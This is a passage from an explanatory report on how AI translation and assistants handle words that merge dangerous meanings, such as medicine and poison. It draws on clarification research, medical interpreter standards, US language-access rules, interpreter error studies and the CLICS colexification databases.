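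A split answer about a dangerous substance leaves the user to choose the branch, and people who would have answered a clarifying question wrongly may also choose the wrong branch. Suppose the answer said "if it is medicine, give 5 ml", and one parent in ten followed the wrong branch. Those mistakes would add 4.94 to the loss, the same amount that wrong replies add when the model asks, and bring the total to 9.94, which is worse than asking. An answer is safe under both readings only if following the wrong branch is harmless. Sending the parent to the label meets this condition, because a pesticide label gives no dose for a child.

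Answering each reading separately works best when there are few readings. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" Participants could name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made them more likely to list everything when there were four drinks, and more likely to ask when there were eight. A word with two readings is more like the four-drink case.

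In translation, a model can do the equivalent of splitting an answer by keeping the original word and adding a gloss, a short explanation of what the word covers. A model translating for the doctor in the Ramirez case could have written "He is *intoxicado* (ill from something he ate, drank or took)." The doctor would have seen that the word covers illness from food as well as drugs. The gloss makes the sentence longer, and it works only if the model knows everything the word can mean and the reader doesn't skip the brackets. If a text is full of ordinary merged words, glossing them all would make it too tedious to read.

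An AI model should give urgent advice first. If both readings call for the same first step, the user shouldn't have to read about the difference before taking it. The wording of that step may matter too. A 2025 review by Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes an Australian study of emergency calls for people whose hearts had stopped. Callers agreed to attempt resuscitation more often when the dispatcher presented it as what would happen next than when asked whether they were willing.

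A model can also ask and give safe advice in the same message. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that need answers from one busy person. An agent in this setting can carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and having more such work can make it worthwhile to ask sooner, because the person can reply in the meantime. Similarly, a model can write "Don't give any yet" and "What does the label say?" together, so that the parent has safe advice while looking for the bottle.

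### Delay in an emergency

Imbriaco and colleagues report that survival after a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for each minute without help. At that rate, taking half a minute to ask and answer a question before help begins lowers survival by about 3.5–5%, and language barriers make every question slower.

Los Angeles provides some evidence on the effects of asking fewer questions. In December 2014, its fire department replaced the script that its emergency call-takers had used for 25 years. Under the new script, call-takers were to ask fewer questions before instructing callers in chest compressions, and to treat vague answers about whether the patient was conscious or breathing normally as a sign of the gasping that follows a cardiac arrest. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary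 Resuscitation*, compared recorded calls from a three-month period before the change with calls from the same months a year later.

Among callers with limited English, the median time before the call-taker recognised a cardiac arrest fell from 175 seconds to about 102. The share who gave chest compressions under instruction rose from 27% (7 of 26) to 63% (22 of 35), though the text of the study gives 28% and 69%. The increase among fluent speakers was much smaller. Survival among patients whose callers had limited English hardly changed, with 3 of 26 leaving hospital alive before the new script and 4 of 35 after, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study also can't show which part of the script helped, though the researchers suspect the simpler opening questions.

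These results count against long questioning, but they don't support guessing the most likely meaning. The call-takers still asked about consciousness and breathing. When the reply was unclear, they acted on the dangerous reading, which is the right choice under the expected-loss rule when a missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm. A model in the same position should give the urgent instruction first and ask only questions whose answers could change the next step.

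### Too many questions

People who use an assistant every day may start to ignore its questions, much as doctors and nurses sometimes ignore warnings from hospital software. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that staff sometimes dismiss more than 90% of medication warnings, and that once dismissal becomes a habit they miss the true ones. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, so the link may not be causal.

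Ranking the warnings may help. In the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, middle-level warnings 54%, and reminders 1%. Mandatory alerts presumably did better partly because they are harder to click past. But staff had to deal with every one of the 52,146 reminders, and only 517 prescriptions changed as a result.

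Some users leave when a chatbot starts asking questions. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* reports that users abandoned 35.6% of 47,684 consultations with the medical chatbot DoctorBot, more than half of them within the first five rounds. Many may have been just trying it out, so the questions weren't necessarily why they left. But in the worked example, if even one parent in ten left at the question and gave the child a dose anyway, asking would lose 3 more, which would eliminate its advantage over the safe answer. This is another reason to put "Don't give any yet" in the same message as the question.

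Models given a general instruction to ask can ask too many questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who revealed only a fixed set of preferences. Telling the model to clarify any ambiguity it detected cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. It also raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83, more than doubled the length of conversations, and slightly lowered accuracy. A more detailed prompt, written after reviewing 600 conversations, kept repeated questions at 0.15 but reduced wrong assumptions only to 0.68. The harm depends on the task, since the plain instruction caused almost no repetition on requests for charts.

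A good question may also make users trust the answer that follows too much. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a two-week wait for a lock needed within one week.

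People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39%. The effect was strongest for mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about, where 60% of them accepted the answer, compared with 43% for other mistakes. They accepted more of the correct answers too, so some of the extra trust was deserved.

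The same thing could happen with the parent's bottle. After telling the model that the bottle holds a medicine, the parent may feel that the model has dealt with the danger and check the dose less carefully. The estimated burden of a question should include this effect, along with the interruption, the effort of replying and the wait, which Wang and colleagues count separately. A figure of 2 may therefore be too low for a question that a model asks routinely.

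### Who sets the losses

Someone has to decide that poisoning a child counts for 1,000 and a missed dose for 20, because no measurement can settle those figures. Medicine has had the same problem for half a century. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is still no agreed way to find the probability at which a doctor should start treatment, and that the right level varies with the patient's condition and with how doctors and informed patients weigh the risks. Doctors act anyway, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is fairly unlikely because it can kill quickly. A doctor would want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

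People may give too little weight to the stakes when deciding whether to ask. In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an unclear request. A mistake could be trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, but their ratings depended much more on whether there was any uncertainty at all.

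A model that never asks and always acts on the most likely reading in effect treats every mistake as equally bad. Writing down how bad each mistake would be at least lets doctors, developers and users see the assumptions and argue about them.

If the parent's reply is reliable, asking is the best policy whether treating the pesticide as medicine loses 100 or 10,000. Its expected loss is 2 in both cases, although guessing "medicine" comes close at 3 when the loss is only 100. If one reply in ten is wrong, guessing "medicine" becomes the best policy when the loss is 100, but when it is 10,000 the reply is too weak to justify giving a dose. The model would then have to treat the bottle as pesticide whatever the parent said, so asking would be worthless and the safe answer would be best, with an expected loss of 5.

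## The case for leaving the decision to a qualified human

Medical interpreters and translators have long dealt with words that merge dangerous differences, and their professions have written rules for handling them. Under those rules, an interpreter should ask the speaker what they mean, and a translator should find out what readers understand. A model that refers a doubtful word to one of them benefits from that training. But interpreters and translators also make mistakes, and most people who ask a chatbot a question don't have access to either.

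### Interpreters ask the speaker

The US *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, give the example of an interpreter who asks a speaker to pause or slow down. An interpreter who needs an explanation should first tell everyone present, for example by saying "I, the interpreter, did not understand". Otherwise the doctor hears an unexplained exchange in the patient's language, and the patient may think the question came from the doctor.

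NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, written for a draft revision of the standards, addresses merged words more directly. Interpreters should ask whenever a word's meaning in context is unclear. They may ask a patient to explain a word whose meaning varies by region, such as "intoxicado", or ask a doctor to describe a medical term that has no equivalent in the patient's language.

Suppose the parent of the boy who is *intoxicado* takes him to a clinic. An interpreter who followed this guidance would do roughly the following:

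1. The interpreter asks the parent to pause.
2. In English, the interpreter tells the doctor that the word can cover illness from food, drink or drugs, and that a question about it will follow.
3. In Spanish, the interpreter asks the parent to explain what they mean by it.
4. The interpreter passes on the whole reply, including any "I don't know", and the doctor decides what to ask or do next.

Under the draft, interpreters should let the participants clear up a misunderstanding themselves instead of resolving it for them, so the interpreter does not choose between food poisoning and an overdose. Handing a word to an interpreter therefore mostly means having someone else ask about it. That person may know how Cubans use the word and can often see the patient, and a doctor is there to follow up on the answer.

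The same duty applies to vague English. In one of the draft's scenarios, a doctor tells a dying patient's family that the plan is "comfort measures only". The interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or only controlling pain, because the family needs to know which.

When no single word fits, an interpreter may describe the idea instead. NCIHC's *Supplements*, another draft document, prompts interpreters to consider whether they have told the speaker how they expressed the term. A model that adds a gloss to a translation could likewise show the user the gloss in the user's own language, so that the user can correct it before anyone acts on it.

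Under the draft, interpreters should also keep checking a word after they have chosen it, and openly correct it if later remarks show that it was wrong. This is a useful safeguard against a bad first guess if the conversation goes on long enough to reveal the mistake before anyone treats the patient.

All of this depends on the interpreter having a doubt. One of the draft's prompts is "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" An interpreter who is confident but wrong will answer yes and carry on. A confidence threshold in a model has the same weakness. According to *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, a second set of US standards, interpreters who know their subject well need to ask for less clarification, and those with limited proficiency should make sure they understand a message before converting it. But an interpreter with a limited vocabulary is less likely to know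 that a familiar word has a second meaning.

### Translators test the text on readers

A translator of written material can put questions to the author but rarely to the people who will read the translation. For questionnaires in which patients report on their own health, ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research, published guidelines in 2005 that deal with this problem. Four of their steps bear on merged words:

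1. *Forward translation.* At least two translators independently translate the text into the target language.
2. *Reconciliation.* The team compares the versions, settles the differences and produces a single text.
3. *Back-translation.* Another translator, who has not seen the original, translates that text back into the source language, and the team compares the result with the original.
4. *Cognitive debriefing.* An interviewer gives the translation to a few people from the target group, typically five to eight, and asks what they understood.

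In the earlier example, a Vietnamese patient has a blue tablet and a green one. If one forward translator writes *xanh* and the other writes a longer phrase that means sky blue, the difference will come up at reconciliation. If both write *xanh*, it won't, and it may not come up in back-translation either.

Cognitive debriefing is the step most likely to expose the problem, because it checks what readers do with the text, while the earlier steps compare one text with another. But the result depends on what the interviewer asks. Readers asked whether they understand the sentence will probably say yes. If the interviewer instead puts both tablets on the table and asks which one to take in the morning, some may pick up the green one.

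A handful of readers will usually catch a common misunderstanding but can easily miss a rare, dangerous one. If half of all readers would choose the green tablet, the chance that five readers all choose the blue one is about 3%. If only one reader in ten would choose the green tablet, that chance rises to 59%, and with eight readers it is still 43%.

Nobody can assemble translators and readers for each chat message, but a developer can do it once for text that a model reuses, such as its emergency instructions or the phrases it uses to tell a medicine from a pesticide. Debriefing the readers would show, for example, whether parents understand "the kind people spray on crops" as the developer intended.

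### What the law requires

US law already requires a human to check some machine translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules under it in 2024. The rules apply to virtually all organisations in the health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025).

Under the federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, a covered organisation's machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The accuracy condition should cover an instruction about which tablet to take, even if the instruction relies on a merged word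 like "blue", which may look neither complex nor technical because it is one of the first words a learner meets.

The idea is older than the 2024 rules. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reported that an earlier version already required a qualified translator to check and edit a document when automated translation was the only tool used. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, also from Slator, reports that when HHS proposed the current wording in 2022, it argued that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use. Those studies tested much weaker systems than today's, so they are poor evidence about current models, but the requirement doesn't lapse when models improve.

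Two later legal changes leave the review requirement in place. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rules that dealt with gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest, including the protection against national origin discrimination, which is the legal basis for language access. In July 2026 HHS removed the provisions against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group from its rules under Title VI, an older civil rights law. That change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), though it removes a separate ground for complaints about language barriers. The review requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, so it appears to apply in December 2026.

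The rules are less clear about live speech. A hospital that needs to provide interpreting must offer a qualified interpreter, but Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI. A reviewer can check a leaflet before a patient reads it, but a conversation has usually moved on before anyone can check a transcript.

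Review of written text can also come too late. In a December 2024 letter, HHS told organisations to have critical machine translations reviewed "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. That phrase may allow staff to use an urgent translation before it is checked, and a patient could take the wrong tablet in the meantime.

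The rules are stricter for untrained human interpreters. In an emergency, staff may rely on an unqualified adult only while they look for a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what the first person conveyed. The same applies to children. A hospital today could therefore use Willie Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend only until it found a qualified interpreter, and the later check would give someone a second chance to ask about "intoxicado".

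Guidance in other countries is similar. NHS England's 2018 guidance for primary care advised against automated services such as Google Translate because nobody could vouch for the quality of the translations. Ireland's health service, the HSE, gives emergency staff a multilingual aid to use before they request an interpreter or while they wait for one. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* describes a national guide that distinguishes untrained helpers from professional interpreters and reserves the word "certified" for professionals who have passed rigorous tests, not just a short screening test by an employer or agency. These distinctions matter because the value of leaving a decision to a human depends on that person's qualifications.

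### How often interpreters make mistakes

Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 paediatric emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families in Massachusetts and searched the transcripts for errors. They then judged which errors could have had clinical consequences. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of such studies, gives these results, in which each percentage is a share of the errors made in that group:

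| Who interpreted | Visits | Potentially consequential | Omissions | False fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% | 41.9% | 13.6% |
| Untrained interpreter | 27 | 22% | 46.3% | 31.6% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% | 54.2% | 35.9% |

"False fluency" means using a word or phrase that is wrong or doesn't exist in the language. It is the error category closest to a mistake over a merged word, and professionals had by far the lowest share of it. Training also seems to matter. Of the errors made by professional interpreters with more than 100 hours of training, 2% were potentially consequential, compared with 12% for those with less.

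An untrained interpreter did no better than having no interpreter on the main measure, which supports the legal restrictions on using relatives. But the study did not assign families to interpreters at random, so the visits may have differed in other ways. The share of errors that are serious also doesn't show how likely a visit is to go wrong. An interpreter who makes a hundred trivial errors and two serious ones has a lower share than one who makes five trivial errors and one serious one, despite making more serious errors.

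In an earlier study, from 2003, Flores and colleagues examined only 13 recorded visits. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* reports that 63% of the errors they found had a potential clinical consequence. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic, into her child's ears to treat an ear infection. Another said that a steroid cream was for the whole body, when the doctor had meant only a rash on the face. The later figures may differ from 63% because the visits were different or because the researchers judged possible consequences differently.

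Relatives make mistakes when interpreting even if they know the patient's language well. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* examined 20 emergency interviews in Iran in which a relative interpreted between a patient who spoke Azeri and a doctor who spoke Persian. The relatives left out and added more when interpreting the patient's words than when interpreting the doctor's. Those who lived with the patient added the most, perhaps because they felt able to answer on the patient's behalf. If so, a doctor who asks about a merged word may get the relative's opinion instead of the patient's answer.

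Most of the errors in these studies are omissions, additions and plain mistranslations. The figures support using a trained interpreter rather than an untrained one, but they don't show how often a trained interpreter notices a merged word and asks what the speaker means.

### When no interpreter is there

In the mid-1990s, only 15% of US medical encounters with patients who needed language help involved a professional interpreter, according to *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*. In 39%, the interpreter was untrained, and in 46% the patient had no help. Untrained interpreters have become less common since, but in some regions they still handled up to half of interpreted encounters in the early 2010s.

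Demand is high in Europe too. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025 (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Nearly all had to come in person, and most assignments lasted less than an hour. Tallaght, another Dublin hospital, made 10,793 bookings in 17 months, covering 64 languages. Researchers there called interpreters "vital" for patient safety and informed consent (Echo Live, *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*).

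Video calls can shorten the wait for a human interpreter. Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare* describes a trial in a Queensland emergency department, where waits had sometimes reached several hours. A similar service in another Australian state connected patients to an interpreter in 36 seconds on average, and in about 20 seconds for common languages.

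Whether handing over is worthwhile depends largely on the length of the wait. In the earlier example of the parent's bottle, the safe answer had an expected loss of 5. Suppose an interpreter and the parent together still misidentify the bottle 4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, those mistakes add about 2, so handing over beats the safe answer only if the wait and effort count for less than 3. Asking the parent directly counted for 2. A call that connects in half a minute might come in under 3, but a wait of several hours would not.

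Hospitals have started to fill the gap with AI. CardMedic, a tool used in several English hospitals, combines prepared phrases in over 50 languages with live machine translation, and patients can still have an in-person interpreter (The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, *Additional translation tool supports better patient care*). The prepared phrases are a sensible way to handle merged words because people can check them in advance, but the live translations don't get that check. At another trust, the tool was shortlisted for two national patient experience awards (Granger, 2026, *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards*), but patients can be pleased with a conversation even when the tool chose the wrong meaning.

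Monash Health in Melbourne is testing a live translation tool from the company Heidi across its hospitals and clinics, starting with ten languages. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reports that 45% of Monash Health's patients speak a language other than English at home. A network of that size could produce useful evidence if it records errors as well as how often staff use the tool.

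In July 2026, St James's was also looking for a translation tool for urgent moments when staff have to make themselves understood, and for short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. The tool had to be easy to use, comply with data protection law and translate well in a medical context. The hospital set these requirements before choosing a product, so they are not evidence of how well such a tool works.

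In *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column, Emerson (2026) argues that AI translation can succeed in most places if it can work in an emergency department. The argument has some force, since patients there are often frightened and staff have little time. But an emergency department also has safeguards that other places lack. A nurse who reads an odd translation can look at the patient, point to the sore spot, ask again or send for an interpreter. Someone using a chatbot at home may have none of that help, so a tool that does well in the hospital could still mislead them.

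A model can at least help that parent reach a human by giving the number of a poison centre and, in the US, explaining that hospitals have to provide a free interpreter. It can also write a short note for the doctor that keeps the parent's word, *intoxicado*. If the model writes only "intoxicated", even an excellent interpreter who joins later may never know to ask what the parent meant.

### Safety gates that averages can't offset

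Even if AI tools do better than interpreters on average, they may fail on exactly the words that matter most. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a way to keep good averages from hiding such failures. The proposal concerns AI systems that patients talk to, and it covers six areas:

- recognising speech that matters clinically
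- preserving the intended meaning
- fitting the advice to local medical practice
- recognising danger and passing the patient to a human who can realistically respond
- making sure that patients understand what they hear and can act on it
- governance across all of these.

Before testing begins, developers state what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The safety gates are "non-compensatory", meaning that failing one blocks the system's release however well it does on the others. Hussein gives the hypothetical example of a Somali-speaking patient recovering from an operation. The system misses a warning sign, and that alone could prevent its use, even though its average performance is good.

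Such a gate could catch problems like merged words. Suppose a system handles 990 of 1,000 test conversations correctly but mistakes a pesticide for a medicine in the other ten. It would fail despite scoring 99%.

A gate for a rare failure is only informative after a lot of testing. In the parent's case, guessing became worthwhile at a failure rate of one in 500. To be 95% confident that a system's rate is below that, testers would need about 1,500 independent conversations of the relevant kind without a failure. After only 100 such conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. For a language with few speakers online, even 100 realistic conversations may be hard to collect.

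A strict gate that blocks a flawed tool protects patients who would otherwise have a professional interpreter, but it may leave patients worse off if they would otherwise have nobody to interpret, as in almost half of those US encounters in the 1990s. Hussein sets no universal thresholds and ties the tests to a stated use, so a gate could be stricter for a tool that replaces interpreters than for one that helps while a patient waits. But Hussein calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal", and nobody has yet shown that it improves patients' outcomes.

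## What word databases show about shared words

A developer who wants to test a model on merged words first needs a list of them. If only a few are dangerous, the developer can deal with each by hand, for example by telling the model what Cubans mean by *intoxicado*, but if many languages have dangerous ones, the model needs a general policy. The obvious place to look for merged words is CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications. Linguists built it to compare how languages divide up meanings, not to find dangerous words, which limits what its numbers can show.

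### How CLICS finds a shared word

The raw material is word lists, in which linguists record how a language expresses a few hundred or more basic ideas, such as "tree" or "sick". Tjuka and colleagues describe how software turns these lists into a network:

1. Editors match each item in a list to a standard concept in a catalogue called Concepticon. The items "medicine" and "medicine, drug", for example, both go under MEDICINE.
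2. The software goes through the words of each language and groups those with the same form. If a form appears under two concepts, the language colexifies them.
3. The software draws a line between the two concepts. The more language families share the match, the more weight the line has.

French uses *bois* for both wood and forest. Russian and Yukaghir, a language of Siberia, each have one word for tree and wood. Yaqui, a language of Mexico, has one word for tree and forest. In a network of these three concepts built from these four languages, the line between tree and wood has a weight of two, and the other two lines each have a weight of one.

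The fourth edition, CLICS⁴, came out in 2025. It combines 95 collections of word lists covering 3,432 language varieties, including dialects. These varieties represent 2,152 languages from 247 families, and the lists contain about 1.4 million words for 1,730 concepts. The CLICS⁴ web page, *Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications*, now lists 3,447 varieties.

### Medicine and its neighbours

Ancient Greek *pharmakon*, the source of English "pharmacy", meant both medicine and poison. CLICS³, the third edition of the CLICS database, lists 14 language varieties that use one word for both, including Old English (*lybb*), Aymara in the Andes (*ḳulʸa*) and Nung (*ʔjia*), a relative of Thai.

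The 14 varieties belong to 11 language families, so the merger has probably arisen many times. But ten of the 14 are South American, and the list alone can't show why. Speakers may have copied the merger from neighbouring languages, or linguists may have asked for both words more often in South America than elsewhere.

The *Concept MEDICINE* entry in CLICS⁴ gives a count of 15 for poison, under the heading "Links". These counts are almost certainly numbers of language varieties rather than families, because one of them reaches 1,023 and the database has only 247 families. The *Concept POISON* entry in the third edition, CLICS³, gives 14 for medicine, which matches the number of varieties listed and exceeds the number of families.

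Medicine shares a word with tree more often than with any other concept, with a count of 24, presumably because so many remedies come from plants. Examples include Tswana and Hawaiian (CLICS gives Hawaiian *lāʔau* for both). Grass and leaf have counts of nine each. These mergers are mostly harmless because people are unlikely to mistake a tree for a medicine.

Some of the rarer partners are more worrying. Medicine shares a word with tobacco in four varieties, with gunpowder in three, and with fish poison, a substance put in water to stun fish, in two. CLICS also has a list of six varieties for tobacco, including written and spoken Burmese and a regional variety of Thai. The two tobacco counts presumably differ because the word lists changed between editions, so small counts like these are approximate.

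### Fever, colds and feeling ill

CLICS also lists eight language varieties that use one word for both fever and being sick, including Thai, Shan and several languages of north-east India and the Amazon. Someone who uses such a word may mean that they have a high temperature or just that they feel unwell, and a doctor would treat the two differently.

CLICS⁴'s *Concept SICK* entry lists disease and die with counts of 18 each, fever with eight, and poison and the common cold with two each. A word that means both "sick" and "dying" could mislead someone who takes emergency calls, though speakers would first have to confirm that people still use it both ways.

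According to CLICS³'s *Concept COMMON COLD (DISEASE)*, the common cold shares a word with "wind" in 16 language varieties, "cold" in 15, "nasal mucus" in 12, "cough" in three and "sick" in another three. The link with "cough" deserves the most attention. Many diseases can cause a cough, so a model that translates the word as "a cold" when the user meant "a cough" adds a diagnosis the user didn't give.

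### Why the counts don't measure risk

Dividing 15 by 3,432 gives too low a figure (0.4%) for the share of language varieties that merge medicine and poison, because most of the word lists don't contain both words. In CLICS⁴ the average concept has a word from 607 of the 2,152 languages, or 28%. If poison has average coverage and every language with a recorded word for poison also has one for medicine, the share is about 2.5%. If gaps in the records for the two words are unrelated, only about 170 languages have both, and the share is closer to 9%. These rough bounds suggest that the merger is uncommon but not extremely rare.

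A developer can get a better denominator from the data. Snee and List (2026), in *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, provide code that separates languages known to have two different words from those with missing data. For each gap, it also shows whether the questionnaire left out the concept or included it and got no answer. In a trial with 20 languages and 20 concepts, they found that many gaps arose because the questionnaires were too short. The questionnaire used for Rahung, a language of north-east India, lacked seven of the 20 concepts, including pain and hunger.

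CLICS⁴ lacks many of the concepts that matter most for safety. It includes only the concepts that appear most often across languages, which favours basic vocabulary. The published map of the network includes fever, cough and the common cold, but not malaria, tuberculosis or pesticide. CLICS⁴ therefore can't show how many languages use the same word for malaria and for fever in general.

Word lists also record few of a word's senses. A merger appears in CLICS only if someone entered the same form under both concepts, and a compiler who gives one word per concept can easily miss it. For example, CLICS⁴'s *Colexifications for "POISON" and "ARROW"* gives two Ancient Greek words for poison: *pharmakon*, which also means "medicine", and *ios*, which also means "arrow". If the compiler had listed only *ios*, the database would link poison to arrow in Greek but not to medicine.

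#### Matches that mean little

Some shared words are coincidences. Eight language varieties have the same form for "medicine" and "twenty", and it's hard to see any connection in meaning. Such a pair still counts as a colexification, but context will nearly always show which meaning is intended.

Other matches are wrong. CLICS⁴'s *Colexifications for "POISON" and "WRONG"* matches Thai *phít*, "poison", with *phìt*, "wrong". The accents mark different tones, so a Thai speaker hears two different words. The software may have compared transcriptions that leave out the tone. CLICS⁴'s *Colexifications for "MEDICINE" and "ELK"* matches two words of Yuki, a language of California, that differ in most of their letters.

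Linguists can filter out many coincidences by keeping only links that occur in several language families. Rubehn (2026), in *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes*, counts 103,124 links in CLICS⁴. By Tjuka and colleagues' count, only 3,986 of them, about 4%, occur in at least three families. The filter works well for finding general tendencies, since the same coincidence rarely occurs in three unrelated families. It would remove too much for safety work, because a merger found in a single language may still affect millions of people.

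#### Matches that the editors created

The count of 1,023 for sick and painful has a different explanation. Some word lists have a single item for both, which Concepticon calls PAINFUL OR SICK. CLICS³ treated broad items like this as separate concepts, so it found no match between PAINFUL and SICK. CLICS⁴ enters each of these words under both PAINFUL and SICK, which automatically produces a match.

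The editors split 977 words for PAINFUL OR SICK in this way. Splitting can therefore account for up to 977 of the 1,023 matches, and as few as 46 may come from lists that had separate entries for the two concepts. That minimum could be somewhat higher if some varieties have two words for the broad item.

Splitting makes sense for a word like Vietnamese *tay*. Linguists who know that it covers both arm and hand don't ask for each separately, so CLICS³ missed the merger. But a questionnaire with one combined item for pain and sickness may record only one word even when the language has a separate word for each. Tjuka and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "think", which they split into believing and reflecting although they suspect no common questionnaire asks for both. In all, splitting produced 107,921 of the word forms in CLICS⁴, about 7% of the total.

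The database marks these copies, so a developer can exclude them. None of the split items combines medicine with poison, or fever with sick, so splitting didn't inflate the counts for those pairs.

#### Languages are not users

Even a perfect count of languages would be a poor measure of how many people are at risk. Old English and Thai each count as one language, although tens of millions of people speak Thai and nobody has used Old English as an everyday language for centuries. CLICS also doesn't record how often people use a word in each sense, or what happens when a listener picks the wrong one.

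A better estimate for a given word would multiply the number of messages that contain it by the share of those messages whose context leaves the meaning unclear, the chance that the model then guesses wrong, and the harm of that mistake. CLICS provides none of these four numbers, but it can help identify words that might be worth measuring.

Medicine and poison share a word in unrelated language families on several continents, and illness words merge in languages with many speakers. If a model serves users in hundreds of languages, some of them will use such words. Its developer should plan for this, even though nobody yet knows how often these words will cause trouble.

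### When one word sits inside another

CLICS compares whole words, so it misses the link between a word and a compound that contains it. In Thai, *yaa* is the ordinary word for medicine, and "pesticide" is *yaa khaa malaeng*, literally "medicine that kills insects". Even if PESTICIDE were among the concepts in CLICS, a search for identical forms wouldn't connect the two names. Yet if a farmer shortens *yaa khaa malaeng* to *yaa*, the name no longer distinguishes pesticide from medicine.

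The main count may have a similar gap for tobacco. CLICS lists *ja:*, the same word in a different spelling, for both tobacco and medicine in the regional Thai variety. For Tai Khün, a related language, it lists *ja: kwan* for tobacco, which appears to be a compound beginning with the word for medicine. If so, the main count leaves out Tai Khün because of one extra syllable.

Partial colexification covers cases like these. In *Inference of partial colexifications from multilingual wordlists* (2023), the linguist Johann-Mattis List set out a way to find them automatically. Rubehn and List (2025), in *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, distinguish two kinds:

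- In an *affix colexification*, one whole word begins or ends another. In the Chinese dialect of Guilin, the word for "forest" starts with the word for "tree". Thai *yaa* and *yaa khaa malaeng* fit this pattern.
- In an *overlap colexification*, two longer words share a part. In the dialect of Fuzhou, the words for "bark" and "forest" both start with the same syllables for "tree". Thai words for two different products would fit if both started with *yaa*.

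Partial links can far outnumber full ones. In word lists from 329 language varieties, List's method found 4,008 pairs of concepts linked by a full match and 38,215 linked by an affix match. But the ratio depends heavily on how compilers select and filter the data. CLIPS, a newer database of partial colexifications, has 17,176 links, far fewer than the 103,124 full links in CLICS⁴. However, the average CLIPS link occurs in about six language families, compared with fewer than two for CLICS⁴, so its links are less likely to be one-off coincidences.

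The Pompeu Fabra study found that speakers tend to create compounds where a single word would be confusing, which is why compounds matter for safety. For example, two products that come in similar bottles and mix with water in similar ways might end up with related names.

Automatic matching has trouble with compounds too. Rubehn warns that some partial links in CLIPS will be chance resemblances, and gives a Tongan example of a subtler problem. Tongan *mata* means both eye and face, and the word for eyelid, *lau-mata*, contains it. The software links eyelid to face as well as to eye, though the name clearly comes from the eye. Similarly, Hawaiian *lāʔau* means both tree and medicine, so any compound containing it, including names for parts of a tree, would show up as a possible medicine word.

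### Turning the links into a test

A developer could use these databases to build a test of how a model handles dangerous mergers. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. *List candidate pairs.* Start with concepts where a mistake could hurt someone, such as medicine, poison and fever, and collect every language that uses one word for two of them. Snee and List's code can show where the data are missing. Then add compounds from CLIPS, and use dictionaries to cover pesticide, malaria and other concepts that CLICS lacks.
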